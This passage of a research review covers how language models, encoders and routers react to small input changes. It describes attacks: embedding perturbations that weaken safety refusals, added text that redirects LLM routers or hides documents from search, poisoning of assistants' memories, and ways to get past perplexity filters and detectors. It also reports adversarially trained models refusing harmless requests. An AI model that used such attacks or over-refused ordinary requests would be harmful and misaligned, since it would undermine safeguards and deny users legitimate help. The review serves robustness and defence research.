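This is good evidence that the disturbance reaches later tokens through attention. The evidence that the model is chaotic in the mathematical sense is weaker. In a chaotic system, a small difference δ grows on average like

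‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ e^(λt)

where t is the number of steps and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If λ is 0.1, the difference becomes ten times as large every 23 steps. Jaca and colleagues found sudden jumps instead of this steady growth, and they could not estimate λ reliably.

A near-tie between two tokens would be enough to cause such a jump, even if the model dampened small differences at every earlier step. The results therefore show great sensitivity to tiny changes but don't establish whether exponential growth causes it. The reasoning traces also came from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

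### Feeding a blend of tokens back into the model

Jones avoided the problem of sudden token changes by studying a loop in which the model never picks a token. At each step, the model calculates a probability pᵢ for every possible next token. The loop then averages all the token embeddings eᵢ, weighted by those probabilities, and uses the result as the next input:

x_next = Σ pᵢeᵢ

In Jones's loop, if "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" has 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "yes" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "no". Ordinary generation picks one of the two words and adds it to the text. The loop also keeps the prompt fixed and replaces the one vector after it at every step, so earlier outputs affect later ones only through that vector.

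Because this loop changes smoothly, Jones could measure Lyapunov exponents directly. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, some settings led to repeating text and others to chaos, with a positive exponent and no repeating cycle. The settings were the temperature T, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and the strength of a fixed vector added inside the network. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, a small change in the input is multiplied at each step by

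(1/T) · C · J

where J describes how the final hidden state responds to the input, and C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. C is large when tokens with very different embeddings compete. As with attention weights, an even split between two tokens has the largest effect, so close competition makes this loop more sensitive, although the loop never has to choose between them.

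Jones then ran loops from the smallest model twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. In 64-bit arithmetic, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. When the grouping stayed the same, every run was identical. These results are strong evidence that chaos amplifies rounding errors in the loop. In bfloat16, even the two runs of repeating loops diverged within one or two steps, so a stable loop gives little protection against large rounding errors.

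The consequences for ordinary generation are much less clear. Jones also tested Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds back blended tokens but lets the text grow. On the same 256 mathematics problems, changing the batch size altered 21% of Soft Thinking's answers, compared with 2.3% for ordinary generation. But when the procedure fed back only the most probable token instead of a blend, changing the batch size still altered 17.6% of answers, so blending explains little of the difference. The procedure solved only 22% to 30% of the problems, while ordinary generation solved 89%.

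Chaos in the loop did not predict accuracy either. Across 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate in ordinary generation on prompts that made its loop chaotic. After Jones adjusted for problem difficulty, the difference was 0.15 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Irregular token neighbourhoods

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) propose in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that some instability comes from how token embeddings are arranged. They claim that if two prompts have the same meaning but only one contains a token at an irregular point, the model's response to the prompt with that token will probably be less stable. They tested the arrangement but not the stability of the responses.

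The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. Doubling r multiplies the count by four if the tokens are spread evenly over a flat sheet, and by eight if they evenly fill a three-dimensional block. In either case, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line whose slope is the number of dimensions. A sudden change in slope suggests that the tokens around that point don't lie on a smooth, gently curved surface, called a manifold.

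Robinson and colleagues found that only 0.10% to 0.14% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary were irregular: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. A looser test, which allows the number of dimensions to fall as r increases, rejected far fewer tokens and none in Pythia. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so training must affect where the irregular points occur.

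The step from irregular points to unstable outputs relies on a theorem. Let w be the number of tokens the model can read at once, ℓ the length of each embedding and d the dimension of a smooth surface that contains all the tokens. If someone collects m output tokens, with

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

then for almost all possible transformers, the outputs preserve the shape of the space of inputs, including its irregular points. For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the estimate of d is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT-2, one estimate of d requires 1,038 output tokens, more than the 1,024 it can read, while another requires only 38.

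Even where these conditions hold, the theorem doesn't show that outputs near an irregular token are far apart, or that the model's scores change steeply there, because a shape can be preserved while it shrinks. A square shrunk to a thousandth of its size still has four corners. Ordinary generation also never takes small steps around an irregular point, because a text prompt uses each token's exact embedding. A direct test would compare how much responses vary between matched prompts with and without irregular tokens. Robinson and colleagues leave this test to future experiments.

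## Deliberate small changes to a model's input embeddings

Rounding errors sometimes change a model's output by chance, but researchers can also search for the small change to the input embeddings that alters the output most. They keep the text and the model's weights fixed and use the gradient to choose a vector δ to add to the embeddings. Because the text stays the same, the distance between the original and altered inputs under a separate text encoder would be exactly 0, however much the outputs differ.

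### How the tests work

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this method to text, using an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector x and calculated

δ = −ε g/‖g‖, where g = ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

Here y is the correct label, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives it, and ε is the length of the perturbation. The gradient g points in the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest, so moving in the opposite direction lowers the probability of the correct label fastest.

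For example, if g is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1, then δ is (−0.06, −0.08). The gradient has length 5, so the log-probability falls by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which lowers a probability of 90% to about 55%. If the embedding had thousands of dimensions instead of two, a random perturbation of the same length would hardly change the probability.

The formula uses a linear approximation of the log-probability, which is accurate only for very small ε. Many later studies use several small steps instead, recalculating the gradient each time and reducing the total change to the limit whenever it exceeds it.

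### What counts as small

A perturbation of length 0.1 is tiny for an embedding of length 10 and large for one of length 0.2. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the total distance allowed grows with the number of coordinates. When each coordinate can move by up to 0.01, the embedding of one token with 4,096 coordinates can move by up to 0.64 in Euclidean distance, and the joined embeddings of a 100-token prompt can move by up to 6.4.

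The network could have made any fixed limit ε insignificant by learning longer embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to give each coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They found that an ε of 5.0 worked well for film reviews, which averaged 239 words, with 256 numbers in each word's embedding. The joined vector for a review of that size has a length of about 247, so the perturbation was about 2% as long.

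Another way to judge a perturbation's size is to compare it with the distance from the original embedding to the nearest other token. If that token is 0.8 away, any perturbation shorter than 0.4 leaves the embedding closest to its original token. Researchers sometimes call a change imperceptible because the closest token stays the same, but this is a weak standard in high dimensions. Another token becomes the closest only if the perturbation goes at least halfway towards it, and a random perturbation moves very little towards any particular token. With 4,096 coordinates and 32,000 other tokens, all 0.8 away, a random perturbation typically moves only about 6% of its length towards even the token it approaches most. A random perturbation of length 5 would therefore almost never change the closest token, even if the embedding itself had a length of only 1.

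In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran this check on random noise they added to embeddings during training. In 5,200 sampled training texts, no token's noisy embedding was closer to a different token's embedding than to its own original, at any noise level used in their main results. So the noise didn't turn words into other words, but that alone doesn't mean it was small compared with the embeddings.

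A perturbed embedding usually matches no text, so using one requires direct access to the model's input vectors, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues presented their method as a way to train more accurate classifiers, not as a defence against attackers. Tests with perturbed embeddings measure how a model behaves on vectors between those of real tokens, which may differ from how it behaves on text a user can type.

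### Early results on text classifiers

Miyato and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed embeddings and then tested them on ordinary text. On the film reviews, the error rate was 7.39% without perturbations, 7.20% with random ones and 6.21% with adversarial ones. Across the 25,000 test reviews, the classifier trained with random perturbations made about 48 fewer errors than the one trained without any, which could easily be chance, while the one trained with adversarial perturbations made about 295 fewer.

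A variant of this method chooses the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities. This requires no labels, so the model can also train on unlabelled reviews. The variant did better still, lowering the error rate to 5.91%, compared with 6.78% for random perturbations on the same reviews. But on a collection of short film-review snippets with few labelled examples, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

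The training also changed which words were close together. Before adversarial training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", with a cosine similarity of 0.64, probably because the two words appear in similar sentences. Adversarial training lowered the similarity to 0.54 and made "bad" the 19th-nearest neighbour, whereas random noise lowered the similarity only to 0.62. The classifier has to give the same answer everywhere near "good" and the opposite answer everywhere near "bad", so the two words must be far enough apart. In this case, training made embedding distance a better guide to the task.

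These error rates compare ways of training a classifier. They don't show how often a small perturbation flips a finished model's answer.

### Changing a language model's answer or explanation

In *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B three students' scores in a mathematics test and asked who had done best. The model correctly named Marko, who scored 91. After they perturbed the embeddings of the same prompt, it named Milan, who scored 88. This is a single selected example, and the paper gives neither the size of the perturbation nor a success rate, so the example shows only that such a change is possible.

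In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had five models answer each question before explaining the answer, and looked for perturbations that would spoil the explanation but keep the answer correct. Each embedding coordinate could move by up to 0.02 for one-step arithmetic problems, 0.005 for GSM8K and 0.03 for yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. GPT-3.5 judged the explanations.

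The table shows what happened to questions that each model originally answered correctly, averaged over the three datasets. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

| Model | Correct answer, sound explanation | Correct answer, faulty explanation | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3% | 15.2% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.2% | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% | 5.8% | 26.7% |
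| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3% | 8.8% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 30.0% | 15.2% | 54.8% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the middle column, which they interpret as evidence that a model's explanation can be inconsistent with its answer. But wrong answers were more common than the middle-column result in every model, and were the most common result in three of the five, even though the researchers had chosen the perturbations to preserve the answer.

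The evidence about explanations is fairly weak. GPT-3.5 agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time. If it wrongly rejected one sound explanation in ten, that alone could produce the whole 7.1% for Mistral. One of the published successes also doesn't fit the definition. A dog's owner gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left, and the model wrongly answers that she started with 15, but its explanation then repeatedly arrives at the correct number, 12.

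The size of the changes is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues describe their limits as percentages of the embedding space, but their algorithm applies them as fixed amounts. Applied that way, the limits let a token's 4,096-coordinate embedding move by up to 0.32 on GSM8K and 1.92 on the general-knowledge questions, which might be longer than the embedding itself.

Neither study reports a comparison between its embedding changes and random noise of the same size, though one would help. The closest comparison is a separate experiment in which Jiang and colleagues inserted extra tokens into GSM8K questions. Llama-3-8B gave a faulty explanation with a correct answer 10.0% of the time when the tokens were random and 14.7% when they were chosen by gradient, so most of the effect in that experiment didn't depend on choosing the tokens carefully.

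The models that were most accurate on the original questions tended to be the most easily disturbed, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that training for accuracy may produce sharper decision boundaries. Five models are too few to establish this, especially since Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B.

Researchers have also found that changes to input embeddings can weaken a model's safety refusals. One such paper, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so its results don't show whether small changes have this effect.

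Success also depends on how thoroughly the experimenter searches. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single gradient step succeeded on 12.6% of prompts for Qwen3-4B, while ten steps succeeded on 35.6%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate rose from 24.5% to 72.1%. If the models' scores were linear, one step would give the best perturbation within the limit, so the improvement suggests that the scores curve considerably over these distances. A low success rate for a quick search is therefore poor evidence that a model is stable.

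### Random noise during training

Random noise can be useful in training even though it seldom finds a model's weak points. For a text of L tokens, each embedded as d numbers, Jain and colleagues drew each noise value uniformly between −1 and 1, then multiplied it by α/√(Ld). The noise across the whole text therefore has a Euclidean norm of about α/√3, regardless of the text's length. With α = 5, that norm is about 2.9, and the noise on each token of a 100-token text has a norm of about 0.29.

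LLaMA-2-7B scored 29.79% on AlpacaEval after ordinary fine-tuning on a set of instructions, and 64.69% after fine-tuning with this noise. The score is the percentage of the time that GPT-4 prefers the model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model. Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU stayed about the same.

Some of the gain came from longer responses, which judges tend to prefer. The average length grew from 375 characters to 1,062. But length doesn't explain the whole gain. In a similar experiment with LLaMA-1, asking a model trained without noise for long and comprehensive responses raised its score from 32.36% to 48.01%, while training with noise raised it to 61.99%. Jain and colleagues suspect that noise stops the model from memorising the exact wording of a small training set. The model trained with noise reproduced less of that wording, and it predicted text from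 another instruction dataset slightly better.

Random noise also beat adversarial perturbations in one comparison by Jain and colleagues, scoring 67.45% against 63.48%, while ordinary training scored 62.30%. Miyato and colleagues found the reverse. The test had only 805 prompts, so chance may account for part of the four-point gap. The measures also differed, since Miyato and colleagues counted classification errors and Jain and colleagues measured which responses a judge preferred. Neither result shows how well the trained models would handle noise in use.

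### Why the changes seldom transfer between models

A perturbation that works on one model usually fails on another, even if both give the same answers to ordinary text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two models that compute the same function but represent texts differently.

Suppose one model represents a text as (a, b) and scores it with weights (1, 0), so the score is a. A second model represents the same text as (b, a) and uses weights (0, 1), so its score is also a. Adding (0.1, 0) to each representation raises the first model's score by 0.1 but doesn't change the second's. Editing the text would affect both scores equally, because it would change a and b in the same way in both models.

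For the general case, let w be the first model's weights and let a rotation Q relate the two representations. A perturbation δ changes the first model's score by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). The most effective δ of a given length points along w, and the share of its effect that carries over is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If the rotation is random, R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the perturbation pushes the second model's score the wrong way. The average size of R is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates this is only 1.2%, and the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

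Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. Changes to the pixels often worked on several classifiers, while changes to the hidden states mostly worked only on the classifiers used to choose them. Changes at the earliest layer they tested transferred somewhat better, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much.

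In an experiment on language models, researchers trained 80 extra input vectors to change one model's responses, then placed the same vectors before prompts to other models. The vectors had almost no effect on independently developed models, but they usually worked on different fine-tuned versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their effect on the original model varied a lot between runs, but even vectors that strongly affected it failed on independently developed models. Adding 80 vectors to a prompt is not a small change.

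The models' internal geometry fits this explanation. For the same text, the representations of two fine-tuned versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, while those of two independent models were below 0.05. Gupta and colleagues also compared how models arrange a collection of texts, using CKA, a measure unaffected by rotation. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. Two models can therefore arrange texts in nearly the same way but along different directions. That similarity may be enough for a router to use one model's hidden states to find neighbours for another, as Torti and colleagues did, but it isn't enough to reuse a perturbation across models.

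### What training on perturbed embeddings gains and costs

Adversarial training repeats two steps. It finds the perturbation that does the most damage to the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model responds well despite it. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

where L measures how bad the response is and E is the average over training examples.

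Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed embeddings during training to make five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests more reliably. They let each token's embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Although the models trained on vectors that match no text, they also became much more resistant to prompts that people or programs had altered. Fine-tuning the model Gemma in otherwise the same way, but without perturbations, did not produce this gain.

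Working with embeddings is also much faster than searching for harmful text. On the same hardware, one weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with about 26 minutes for an earlier method that trained on altered prompts. The faster method also gave better protection. One kind of altered prompt succeeded against the model Zephyr 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the earlier method.

One version of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attack in the main tests. Since those tests used only 40 requests, its true failure rate for any one kind of attack could still be as high as about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to perturbed embeddings and resistance to altered text, but judging by the p-value, they compared only four models.

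The training also made all the models somewhat worse on ordinary benchmarks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings, larger perturbations made the model more robust but lowered its MMLU score, and the most robust versions were no longer useful.

Adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Training Zephyr with the earlier method made it stable against some changes, but it refused "Tell me a story" and answered "Could you please tell me a story?", probably because the harmful requests in its training data were also commands. Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because they often leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. The models trained on perturbed embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests, though Xhonneux and colleagues noticed some of the same sensitivity to phrasing in them.

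*MixAT* (2025) tries to improve this trade-off by combining perturbed embeddings with altered text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT takes about as long to run as training on embeddings alone.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theory of why training on perturbed embeddings helps against altered text. They prove an upper limit on the error that altered inputs can cause, and this limit falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. The limit also depends on the embedding matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. A large singular value can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the embedding, possibly larger than any used in training. Very small singular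 values also weaken the guarantee.

Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty that keeps the singular values close to one another. In tests on six language models and six kinds of attack, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and general ability than the original method. The proof covers only a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, with inputs that can vary continuously. Real prompts consist of separate tokens, and replacing a token can move its embedding much further than 5% or 10% of its length.

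## Text edits that mislead the encoder measuring the distance

Changing a model's input embeddings requires direct access to the model, but anyone can edit a prompt. A separate encoder often determines whether the edited text still counts as similar to the original. It can place two texts close together despite an important difference, or far apart despite a trivial one. Both errors occur in ordinary text, and people can also cause them deliberately.

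### Word swaps that pass a similarity check

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It accepts a replacement only if an encoder rates the sentences before and after it as similar enough. The table shows the results for BERT on 1,000 texts from each of five collections.

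| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| News stories, by topic | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Real and fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |

BERT dates from 2018, so these figures are poor evidence about current models. The edited texts were also not very close to the originals. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.57 is a distance of 0.93, about two thirds of the distance between perpendicular vectors. This may be because the published algorithm compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Two successive changes that each keep the cosine at 0.9 can lower the cosine with the original to 0.62.

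Many of TextFooler's edits changed the meaning of the text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the edits preserved meaning. The average was 3.28, below 4 ("agree"). In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched its label from positive to negative. The new label is arguably correct, and the mistake in cases like this is that the similarity check accepted the edit.

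Jin and colleagues reported that human judges found the edited texts similar to the originals. But Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports a more direct test, in which people labelled the edited texts. When the task was to decide whether two questions ask the same thing, people gave the original label to only 71.5% of TextFooler's edits. One edit replaced "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised".

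Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The grammar checker probably accounts for some of the fall, and stricter limits also leave fewer replacement words to try. Some of the remaining successes were real mistakes by the classifier. For example, BERT correctly labelled a review that began "Skip the film" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

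### Why adding "not" barely moves an embedding

A sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words, so encoders tend to place them close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports high cosine similarity for pairs like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this problem negation blindness and tests for it by comparing how similar a sentence is to a paraphrase and to a negation.

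Embeddings do contain information about negation, so "blindness" may be too strong a word. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) tested the text encoder of a model that places images and captions in the same space, and found that adding "not" to a caption moved its embedding by 31% of the vector's length. If the length stays the same, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is about 0.95, which would pass many cutoffs.

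However, adding "not" moved the embedding in a fairly consistent direction. Across different concepts, the changes had an average cosine of 0.62 with one another, whereas unrelated directions would average about 0. Ranking images by this direction alone placed those without a concept above those with it 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A probe could therefore detect the negation even though it has little effect on cosine similarity. Similarly, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, but the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes them.

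Longer texts make the problem worse for encoders that average their token vectors. Suppose a text has 100 tokens with vectors of length 1, and an edit replaces one vector with a perpendicular one. The average moves by only √2/100, or about 0.014. The real movement may be larger because an encoder's layers mix information between tokens, so the other vectors also change.

The encoder can be insensitive to changed numbers for the same reason. Replacing 15 with 50 in a long word problem changes one or two tokens but usually changes the correct answer, so a semantic cache that returned the stored answer would usually be wrong. A router might still choose well, because the two problems are probably about equally hard and the same model would suit both. How much this insensitivity matters therefore depends on what the distance is used to predict.

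Further training can make encoders more sensitive to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* trains them on sets of three sentences generated by a language model, using the same contrastive approach as their original training.

### Whether a distance of 1.02 is small

A classifier can be very accurate even when some of the texts it has to tell apart have close embeddings. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained three small BERT-type classifiers to recognise four kinds of prompt: clean prompts, prompts with extra instructions at the beginning, prompts with extra instructions at the end, and prompts obfuscated with unusual characters and other noise. All three were at least 99.3% accurate.

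In the embeddings of one of these classifiers, DistilBERT, the shortest distance between a clean prompt and an obfuscated one was 1.02. Mashaido and Das interpret this as near-overlap and as evidence of a weakness that accuracy doesn't reveal.

The distance of 1.02 can't be interpreted without a scale. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the classifier's final weights by ten would raise it to 10.2 without changing any answers. The study's other measurements provide a scale.

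| Pairs of prompts | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Clean and obfuscated | 24.34 | 4.51 |
| Clean and instructions at the end | 25.65 | 0.23 |
| Obfuscated and obfuscated | 3.33 | 6.23 |

A distance of 1.02 is shorter than the average distance between two clean prompts, so at least one obfuscated prompt lies among the clean ones. But 1.02 is a minimum, so it describes only the closest pair. With 10,000 prompts of each kind, there are 100 million clean-obfuscated pairs, and the minimum doesn't show how many of them are close.

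If a share p of the obfuscated prompts lie among the clean ones and the rest are about 25 away, the standard deviation of the distances would be about 23.5 × √(p(1 − p)), which matches the reported 4.51 when p is about 4%. This rough estimate also gives approximately the right spread among the obfuscated prompts themselves.

Many of these close prompts may be ones the classifier got wrong. It was 99.3% accurate on four equally common kinds of prompt, so it could have mislabelled up to 2.8% of the obfuscated prompts if all its errors occurred there. Mashaido and Das argue that the overlap occurs even when the classifier is right, but they don't report how many of the close prompts it labelled correctly. They also applied the disguises at random, so some "obfuscated" prompts may have come out almost unchanged. The study shows that a few prompts of different kinds can be close, but it is weak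 evidence of a hidden problem beyond the classifier's known errors.

### Rewording that moves the embedding

Encoders also make the opposite mistake of changing the distance when the meaning stays the same. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tested five encoders on nine English datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. An encoder scores high if its cosine similarities rank the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. When a language model reworded the texts, the average score fell by 3.9 points, from about 80 to 76.

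The change ranged from a 10.5-point drop on one dataset to a 0.5-point rise on another. Larger encoders were no more stable. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder lost 4.2 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 5.0. Slight changes in meaning may explain part of the drop, since four language models gave the rewordings average similarity ratings of 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5.

A loss of four points is modest, and nobody was trying to fool the encoders.

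### Added text that changes a router's choice

A customer who pays a fixed price per question gets better value by fooling a router into always picking the expensive model, and someone who wants to harm a company can run up its bills the same way. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding a short piece of meaningless text to a question could make a router pick the expensive model. The tests used four open routers, each set to send about half of the questions to the stronger of two models.

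The same added text redirected 73% to 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weaker model, depending on the router and benchmark. One of the routers resembles kNN in that it gives more weight to past questions whose embeddings are similar to the new question's. For that router, the figure was 90% to 100%.

The added text changed the router's prediction but not the difficulty of the questions. It did little harm to the answers, because the language models mostly ignored it. For the similarity-based router, accuracy rose from 46% to 64% on GSM8K, where the stronger model had a large advantage, and from 61% to 66% on MMLU. The average rating of answers to open-ended questions hardly changed, going from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

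The similarity-based router was easy to redirect partly because many of its decisions were close. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on GSM8K. The added text raised the router's estimate of how likely the stronger model was to give the better answer by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, but this redirected 89.6% of the questions meant for the weaker model. Most of those questions must have been just below the threshold. A different router's estimates rose by an average of 87 points, so close decisions aren't the only weakness.

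Text that Shafran and colleagues developed on one router often worked on another, with success rates between 16% and 82% on MMLU. In 2024 tests of commercial routers, the text redirected 79% to 91% of eligible questions on one service, making answers about 1.7 times as expensive, but only 15% to 21% on another.

Redirecting questions to the weaker model was generally harder, but it can have worse effects if that model is also less safe. For one router, Zhang and colleagues found that redirection raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response from 42.8% to 73.4%.

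### Attacks on search and image comparison

Search systems that rank documents by embedding similarity have the same weakness. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a short piece of text to a document can hide the document from such a search, even if the person adding the text knows nothing about the encoder or what users will search for.

This works because encoders group documents by topic. In one encoder, documents about chemical engineering had cosine similarities of 0.67 to 0.90 with one another, but no more than 0.58 with documents on other topics. If an edit moves a document out of its topic's group in one encoder, it will probably do so in others that group topics similarly. In Li and colleagues' theory, the attack is more likely to carry over when both encoders separate topics well, a property that also makes embeddings useful for search.

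Direct changes to a model's vectors rarely work on other models, but text edits can, because each encoder computes its own embedding from the edited words. Li and colleagues also suggest that ordinary edits could sometimes hide a document by accident.

Image comparison can fail even more completely. *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that compares embeddings to judge whether the same person made two marks on ballots. Small changes to the images, chosen to mislead the system, lowered its accuracy from 95.4% to 38.6%. That is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing if half the pairs match, because the attack made matching pairs look less similar than non-matching ones. Zhao and colleagues had full access to the system while they developed the attack, so the result doesn't show what an outsider could do.

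### Why some encoders are easier to mislead

Encoders that give random pairs of texts a high similarity seem easier to fool. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this trend in attacks on the stored memories that AI assistants search by embedding similarity. The paper compares only a handful of encoders, which also differ in other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Wang and colleagues offer hubness as a plausible explanation. A hub is a vector that is close to an unusually large number of others, so it often appears in search results. A simple model shows why hubs arise more easily when embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and shares a common part, so that two random texts have a cosine of c. A vector that points exactly along the common part has a cosine of √c with every text, which is higher than c.

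A relevant document also resembles the query in the parts they don't share with everything else. If the cosine between those remaining parts is r, the cosine between the whole embeddings is c + (1 − c)r. The hub ranks above the relevant document whenever

r < √c / (1 + √c)

The hub has a higher cosine with the query than a moderately relevant document does, even though it has nothing in particular to do with the query. If random texts have a cosine of 0.1, this holds for relevant documents with r below 0.24. If random texts have a cosine of 0.8, the cutoff rises to 0.47.

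Subtracting the average embedding would remove the shared part in this model. Whitening, a similar correction, improved the translation searches in Hämmerl and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues didn't test the subtraction as a defence, and it might do little against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker could measure similarity after subtracting the same average.

### Defences and attackers who adapt to them

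Tests on ordinary queries measure how often a proxy fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose a router sends 1% of ordinary questions to the wrong model. Someone who finds a reliable way to cause that error could use it every time, raising the error rate on their own questions to nearly 100%. Its accuracy on everyone else's questions would stay the same, so the average over all users might hardly change.

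Attackers can also evade filters designed to detect meaningless added text. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. On GSM8K, one such filter that Shafran and colleagues tested caught 97% of the altered questions for the similarity-based router and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. When they chose added text that also had a normal perplexity, the same filter caught none of the altered questions in the example they report. The new text changed the router's choice for 70% of eligible questions, down from 98% with the earlier text.

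Zhang and colleagues' defence, RerouteGuard, uses embeddings to detect the attack. It compares each new question with four ordinary ones and blocks the question if most of the comparisons suggest that someone has altered it. A version that classified each question by itself wrongly blocked more than 85% of the ordinary questions from MMLU and GSM8K.

The full version detected nearly all the altered questions and wrongly blocked fewer than 4% of the ordinary ones. It takes about 0.009 seconds per question, compared with 8 seconds for the similarity-based router. However, the altered questions in the tests were made with the same three attack methods as those in the training data, so these results don't show how well it would detect questions altered by a new method.

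Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to RerouteGuard. Attackers who could see only the router's and detector's scores never succeeded. Those with full access to both could still find questions that RerouteGuard misjudged, and succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% when there was no defence.

Some defences don't depend on the text. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose questions reach the expensive model unusually often and setting a stricter threshold for them. This could penalise people who really do ask hard questions, and an attacker could avoid it by opening many accounts.
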